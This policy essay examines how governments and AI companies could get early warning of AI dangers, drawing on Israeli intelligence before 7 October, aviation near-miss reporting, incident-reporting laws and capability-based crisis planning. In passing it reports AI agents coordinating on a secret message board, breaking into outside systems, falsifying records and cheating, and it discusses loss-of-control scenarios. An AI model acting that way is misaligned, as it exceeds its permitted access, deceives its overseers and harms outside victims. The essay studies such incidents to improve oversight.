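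Like Proctor's ordinary analysts, an AI company's safety staff have little time for anything beyond their assigned work, in their case a list of tests to finish before a release date. A warning officer inside the company would need the powers the 1979 directive gave: to see every incident record, ask for more data, and go to the chief executive or the board without anyone's permission. At OpenAI, such an officer could have taken the May report of an agents' message board to the people who decided in July to restart the cyber tests.

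### Israel's devil's advocates and 7 October 2023

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite seems likely". Fifty years later it faced the kind of consensus it was created to challenge, as most Israeli officials believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza.

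The head of the unit challenged that belief four times in the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, according to *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, a Times of Israel article relaying a Channel 12 television report. He sent written notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He also made the case in a speech at military intelligence's annual assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

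The officer gave this account in a letter on 3 December, after the attack, when he had good reason to stress that he had been right. But he gave dates and said that the notes had gone to many people, who could have contradicted him. If the account is accurate, he gave a good strategic warning. He named the adversary, the motive and the approximate time, though as far as the report shows, he did not say that Hamas would storm the border.

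Other people had more specific evidence. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, a sergeant in Israel's signals intelligence unit emailed senior officers in late September or early October that a Hamas plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Lawfare describes a noncommissioned officer, possibly the same person, who sent three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilian and military targets. Soldiers watching the border also reported suspicious activity and said their superiors ignored them.

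The devil's advocate therefore had the leadership's attention but reportedly had mostly a general argument, while the sergeant had details of the plan but little influence. A unit that combined the two would have had a much stronger case, so it matters what a devil's advocate is allowed to read and whom junior staff can contact.

Even then, officials might have explained the evidence away. On the night before the Hamas attack, Israeli intelligence received at least five warning signs, including the activation of dozens of mobile phone SIM cards in Gaza. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the army itself found that officials had a plausible explanation for each sign, usually that similar signs had appeared before without an attack.

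Some critics also blame the way Israel divides the work. A 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution points out that military officers, rather than civilian analysts, lead in warning Israel's national leaders of war. A devil's advocate within the military can disagree with a commander's estimate but depends on the commander's own organisation to take the disagreement seriously. The problem may have outlasted the attack. Dozens of intelligence reservists later complained to the state comptroller that rigid adherence to old ideas still stifled dissent, as Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports.

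### When dissent becomes routine

Colleagues can easily discount a devil's advocate's objections because they know the advocate's job is to disagree. An advocate who objects to every estimate is as likely to object to a correct one as to a wrong one, so by Bayes' theorem the objection alone doesn't change the odds that the estimate is correct. A formal right to object is therefore not enough, but an advocate can still change minds by presenting new evidence or finding a weak assumption.

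Langan Riekhof and Lin propose placing the contrarian among policymakers instead. This "policy devil's advocate" would make leaders consider and prepare for events that seem improbable. They compare the role to the Catholic Church's *advocatus diaboli*, who for centuries argued against each candidate for sainthood.

Moving the advocate from intelligence to policy matters because the advocate no longer has to persuade leaders that the accepted estimate is probably wrong, only to get them to write a plan in case it is. In September 2023, Israeli leaders could have asked how quickly soldiers could reach the border villages while still believing that Hamas was deterred. An outsider can also check whether such a plan exists and has been rehearsed, so it is harder to fake than open-mindedness.

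After a surprise, investigators tend to ask why nobody gave a warning, which lets leaders who ignored one blame the analysts. Langan Riekhof and Lin also want investigators to ask why leaders did not heed the warnings, why there was no contingency plan and what harm the inaction caused. They offer no evidence that a policy advocate improves results, and the post could become a formality as easily as an intelligence unit can. A developer could try the idea with little effort, for instance by requiring one senior person to write down, before a risky test restarts, how the test could harm someone outside the company and who would stop it.

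### How aviation pools near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the collection in 1976. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding.

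Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA about anything that seemed dangerous, even if it did no harm. NASA's analysts can phone them for details. The analysts then remove names and other identifying facts, add the report to a public database and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

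AI companies can recognise a pattern of near misses sooner if they pool their reports. In a hypothetical case, each of five companies sees a certain kind of near miss once every five quarters on average, and three cases are enough for anyone to recognise a pattern. A company that sees only its own cases would need 15 quarters on average, almost four years, compared with three quarters if all five shared their reports.

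Copying the aviation system would be difficult, though. Reports would be harder to anonymise, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, whereas aviation has many airlines and hundreds of thousands of pilots. Removing OpenAI's name from a report about 1,200 agents on a secret message board would have done little to hide whose agents they were. Legal protection would also be harder to offer. Pilots mainly fear having their licence suspended, a penalty the FAA can waive, but an AI company fears lawsuits from the people it has harmed, and a safety agency cannot simply give away their right to sue.

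A narrower protection might work. The law could shield a company from penalties for a near miss it reports promptly, but leave it fully liable for any harm that follows, including an attack. The company would then have a reason to report early. Prosecutors might object that they would lose evidence of carelessness, and in some cases they would be right. Aviation regulators accept that loss so they can learn about events they would otherwise miss.

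Pooled reports also don't give reliable rates, because people become more or less willing to report over time. This matters less for warning than for statistics, because a single detailed report can reveal a danger nobody had thought of.

### A clearing house for capabilities and a weekly council

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a clearing house for discoveries about what AI models can do. They adapted the idea from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Developers, testers and outside researchers would report evidence of a dangerous ability to a coordinator. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator would pass the important ones to "defenders", such as government agencies and companies that could analyse and reduce the danger.

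A clearing house of this kind could accept reports of dangers that are not on any developer's list. If a bank found that a model could persuade customers to hand over their savings, it could report this to the clearing house, which could alert other banks. But AI abilities are often harder to fix than software flaws, especially once people have downloaded the model. In that case, defenders have to strengthen the likely targets, so they may need months of notice.

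Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a faster body closer to the president in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). Her AI risks council would meet every week. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities with senior intelligence and security officials. They would cover both closed and open-weight models, as well as intelligence about China.

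The council would ask what the "most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals is, and what to do now if it were true. After each meeting it would write a classified assessment setting out the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge and the steps that would reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and take the most serious risks to the president.

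Easterly says none of this needs a new agency or a new law. Her precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which her agency brought competing technology companies together to share information about threats. She calls it imperfect and says it lacked the regular schedule and accountable official that the council would have. Her account shows that competitors will cooperate on security when a government brings them together, but it doesn't measure how many attacks this prevented.

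The council's main weakness is that, without a law, companies would decide what to share. A company that feared a lawsuit or a delayed product could withhold a report the council needed. Its executives would also help judge the danger of their own products. The government could reduce these risks by having officials without ties to the industry write the assessment, and by comparing each company's reports with outside testers' findings.

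Classifying the assessment would help companies and intelligence agencies speak frankly, but an Australian health agency or a small software company could not read it. The council would therefore need a quick way to send an unclassified warning to a likely victim. The council would also produce 52 worst plausible stories a year. Unless each came with a probability estimate, the White House official would soon have good reason to stop worrying about them.

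### What developers must report

Voluntary pooling now has some legal support. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives January 2026 as the start of California's reporting duty and January 2027 as the start of New York's. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories.

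| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority suited to the danger |
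| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A safety incident as the law defines it | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened | The state |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively after the developer learns of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
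| AI Incident Reporting Act (a bill in Congress) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents | 7 days | The Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress of the most serious |

This description of the bill's provisions comes from the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece published on 6 August. At that time, Congress had passed none of the federal bills the piece describes. The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which Mengesha and colleagues say has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty may have little practical effect until then.

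The deadlines start only when the developer knows about an incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI documented its agent's break-in 54 days after it happened, and no deadline in the table would have shortened that delay. A five-day limit starting on 12 August would have moved the next step 24 days earlier, to 17 August. But reports under the Code go to European regulators, and the victim was an Australian agency. A law meant to limit damage should also require the company to tell the victim.

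For strategic warning, what triggers a report matters more than how soon the report is due. Most of the harms that trigger a report in California involve death or injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is arguable whether the deception clause would cover the agents' falsified records. California probably would not have required a report on the events of May and June, which would have given warning of the July attack.

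The federal bill comes closest to covering such events, because it includes dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. A report on what OpenAI's staff saw around 26 May would have been due by about 2 June, well before the attack on 11 July. A report on the internal takeover they discovered on 5 July would have been due on 12 July, a day after the attack. Both dates depend on the company recognising the events as reportable.

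A broad trigger could also produce too many reports. Agents cheat in minor ways so often that a company could send thousands, and regulators might miss the important one. Regulators could ask for immediate reports of unauthorised access and unexpected cooperation between agents, and a monthly count of everything else.

Secrecy also limits what others can learn from the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, an exemption that protects trade secrets and security details. The Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. These are useful for studying trends, but another developer may repeat a reported mistake several times before the next summary appears.

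### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see near misses that no law requires the company to report. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such embedded evaluators in September 2026. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Dario Amodei presented them as the first of three steps towards pacing AI development.

How much this adds depends on the evaluators' rights. The outside investigators who went to OpenAI after the July attack could examine only the period the company set. A permanent evaluator with similar limits would see more, but might be unable to warn anyone outside the company. The useful rights would be to choose what to examine, read internal incident reports, watch tests of models the company may never release, and contact a regulator without the company's consent.

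Capture by the developer is a serious risk even when evaluators have good access rights. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff, use its computers and perhaps hope to work there may start to see problems the way the company does. American bank regulators, who also station examiners inside the largest banks, rotate them to reduce this risk. But bank examiners have a legal right to see the books, whereas a company can withdraw access that it gave an AI evaluator voluntarily.

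The evaluators could also check whether a model has crossed its developer's published thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues note that these thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders currently have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They want governments to be able to verify and enforce developers' commitments, because competition otherwise tends to overcome voluntary restraint.

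### Who can act on a warning

In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to develop a framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. The Office of Rep. Lieu reports that, according to a White House official, the agencies finished it by the 1 August deadline and were discussing next steps with the industry. The text was still unpublished on 6 August, so outsiders could not tell whether a reviewer who found a danger could delay a release or only advise against it.

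On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor's warning goes first to a company that may lose money by heeding it.

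Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). The appointment gives warnings a named recipient with access to intelligence, which is part of what Easterly asked for. It does not by itself give him the power to order tests or stop a training run. Clayton is also director of national intelligence, and that office may be short of staff. MSNOW reported that an earlier acting director began deep cuts there in July, according to Griffin's *CIA Intelligence Community Staff* (2026).

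The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But a government can report only the incidents it knows about, and it may keep quiet about one that would reveal a secret project or a weakness in its defences.

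The table compares these arrangements with the recipients of compulsory reports and with Easterly's proposal.

| Recipient | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies under the June order | Advanced models to review before release | Unpublished on 6 August 2026 |
| Company boards and auditors under the September accord | The results of the companies' own controls and audits | A board can stop a project; the accord gives outsiders no legal power |
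| Head of the Super Intelligence Force | Warnings that reach him as the president's appointee and intelligence director | Advise the president; the appointment alone adds no power over companies |
| American and Chinese governments | Notice of AI incidents from each other | Respond within their own countries |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Compulsory incident reports | Pass them to other authorities; the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
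| EU's AI Office | Compulsory incident reports | Demand information and test models; the Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it |
| White House official in Easterly's proposal | A weekly classified assessment | Order government tests, convene an emergency response and alert the president |

Of the existing arrangements, the EU's has the clearest legal route from receiving a report to withdrawing a model. But the companies are mostly American, the models they use only internally may never reach the European market, and a formal decision takes time. An engineer inside the company with permission to switch the system off is still the person most able to act in the first hours of an emergency.

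### Preparing without naming the threat

Even a powerful regulator needs to know how to act on a report. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the reporting laws are written on the assumption that governments can work out who caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but that nobody has specified what this requires. They draw on capability-based planning, a method from defence and disaster planning in which "capabilities" are those of governments, not AI models. Planners imagine many different crises, list what a government would need to be able to do in each, and look for abilities that would help in many of them.

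They begin with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intends the outcome and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and they look for a scenario to fit each combination. They choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, because planners who pick freely tend to pick familiar ones. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios American planners once used for national emergencies concerned terrorism.

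Next they list 65 government capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". Raters ask three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario:

- Is it applicable, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it deployable, meaning that a competent government could improvise it in time?
- Is it necessary, meaning that nothing else could realistically take its place?

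They also score its effectiveness ($E$) from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) and its side effects ($X$) from 1 (low) to 3 (severe). Raters write down their reasons before scoring. A government then picks a rule that fits its attitude to risk and counts the scenarios in which each capability passes.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It is applicable, $E \ge 2$ and $X \le 2$ |
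| Decisive only | $E = 3$ and $X \le 2$ |
| Do no harm | $E \ge 2$ and $X = 1$ |
| Load-bearing | It is necessary and $E \ge 2$ |
| Worst case | It is necessary and $E \ge 2$, in scenarios that threaten human existence |

In an invented example, raters judge cutting off a runaway model's computing power to be applicable and necessary but impossible to improvise, with $E = 3$ and $X = 2$, because the cut would also disrupt hospitals that use the same data centre. The measure passes the first, second and fourth rules but fails "do no harm". If it passed the no-regret rule in 14 of 28 scenarios, it would score 50% under that rule, without anyone having to estimate how likely each scenario is.

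Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, because coordination helps in almost every scenario but rarely ends a crisis by itself. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed AI system passed in 32%. If larger studies confirm these results, governments could start with the two coordination abilities before they agree on which AI danger is most likely.

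The pilot also estimated how often a government would need a capability that it could not improvise.

| Class of scenario | Share of ratings in which preparation is needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biological attack | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 36% |

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If that is right, partial preparation may help little. A government with a 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready would have all of them ready only about 28% of the time, assuming the chances were independent ($0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$). For a 90% chance of having all 12 ready, it would need about 99% for each. But one or two raters judged which capabilities were necessary, and a larger panel might find substitutes they had missed.

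Mengesha and colleagues stress that all these results are provisional. The research team assigned the ratings itself, and the effectiveness of anything no government has tried is an informed guess. A full study would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs, with several experts rating many of them. Language models could do some of the rating, but researchers would first have to check them against human experts. The method also measures what a crisis would demand, so it doesn't show what any particular government already has.

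The method also does not entirely avoid the problem of the list. The four classes overlap heavily with the dangers that developers already test for. The team preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm, which tends to leave out slow changes such as emotional dependence on chatbots. One scenario in the library, a race to build human-level AI, had no indispensable capability. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list has a gap or the problem does not call for emergency response.

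The most general capabilities would probably still help with a danger the library doesn't cover. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each class of crisis and check their contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators before they need them. A contact list would have been as useful for the surge of sexualised images on Grok as for a cyberattack. Chatham House, a British research institute, found that in the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, people built such networks of contacts only after the crisis had begun.

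Britain could do this work through its existing National Capabilities Assessment, which examined all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities in 2026. The government's main security risk assessment, by contrast, excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out, across departments, what an AI emergency would require.

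Preparation of this kind makes a precise warning less necessary, but governments still need some warning. They can use the method to identify what they should have ready, but not to decide when to pay for the expensive parts. A contact list is cheap enough to keep permanently. A team that can shut down data centres in several countries at short notice costs much more, and a finance minister will want some evidence of danger before funding it.
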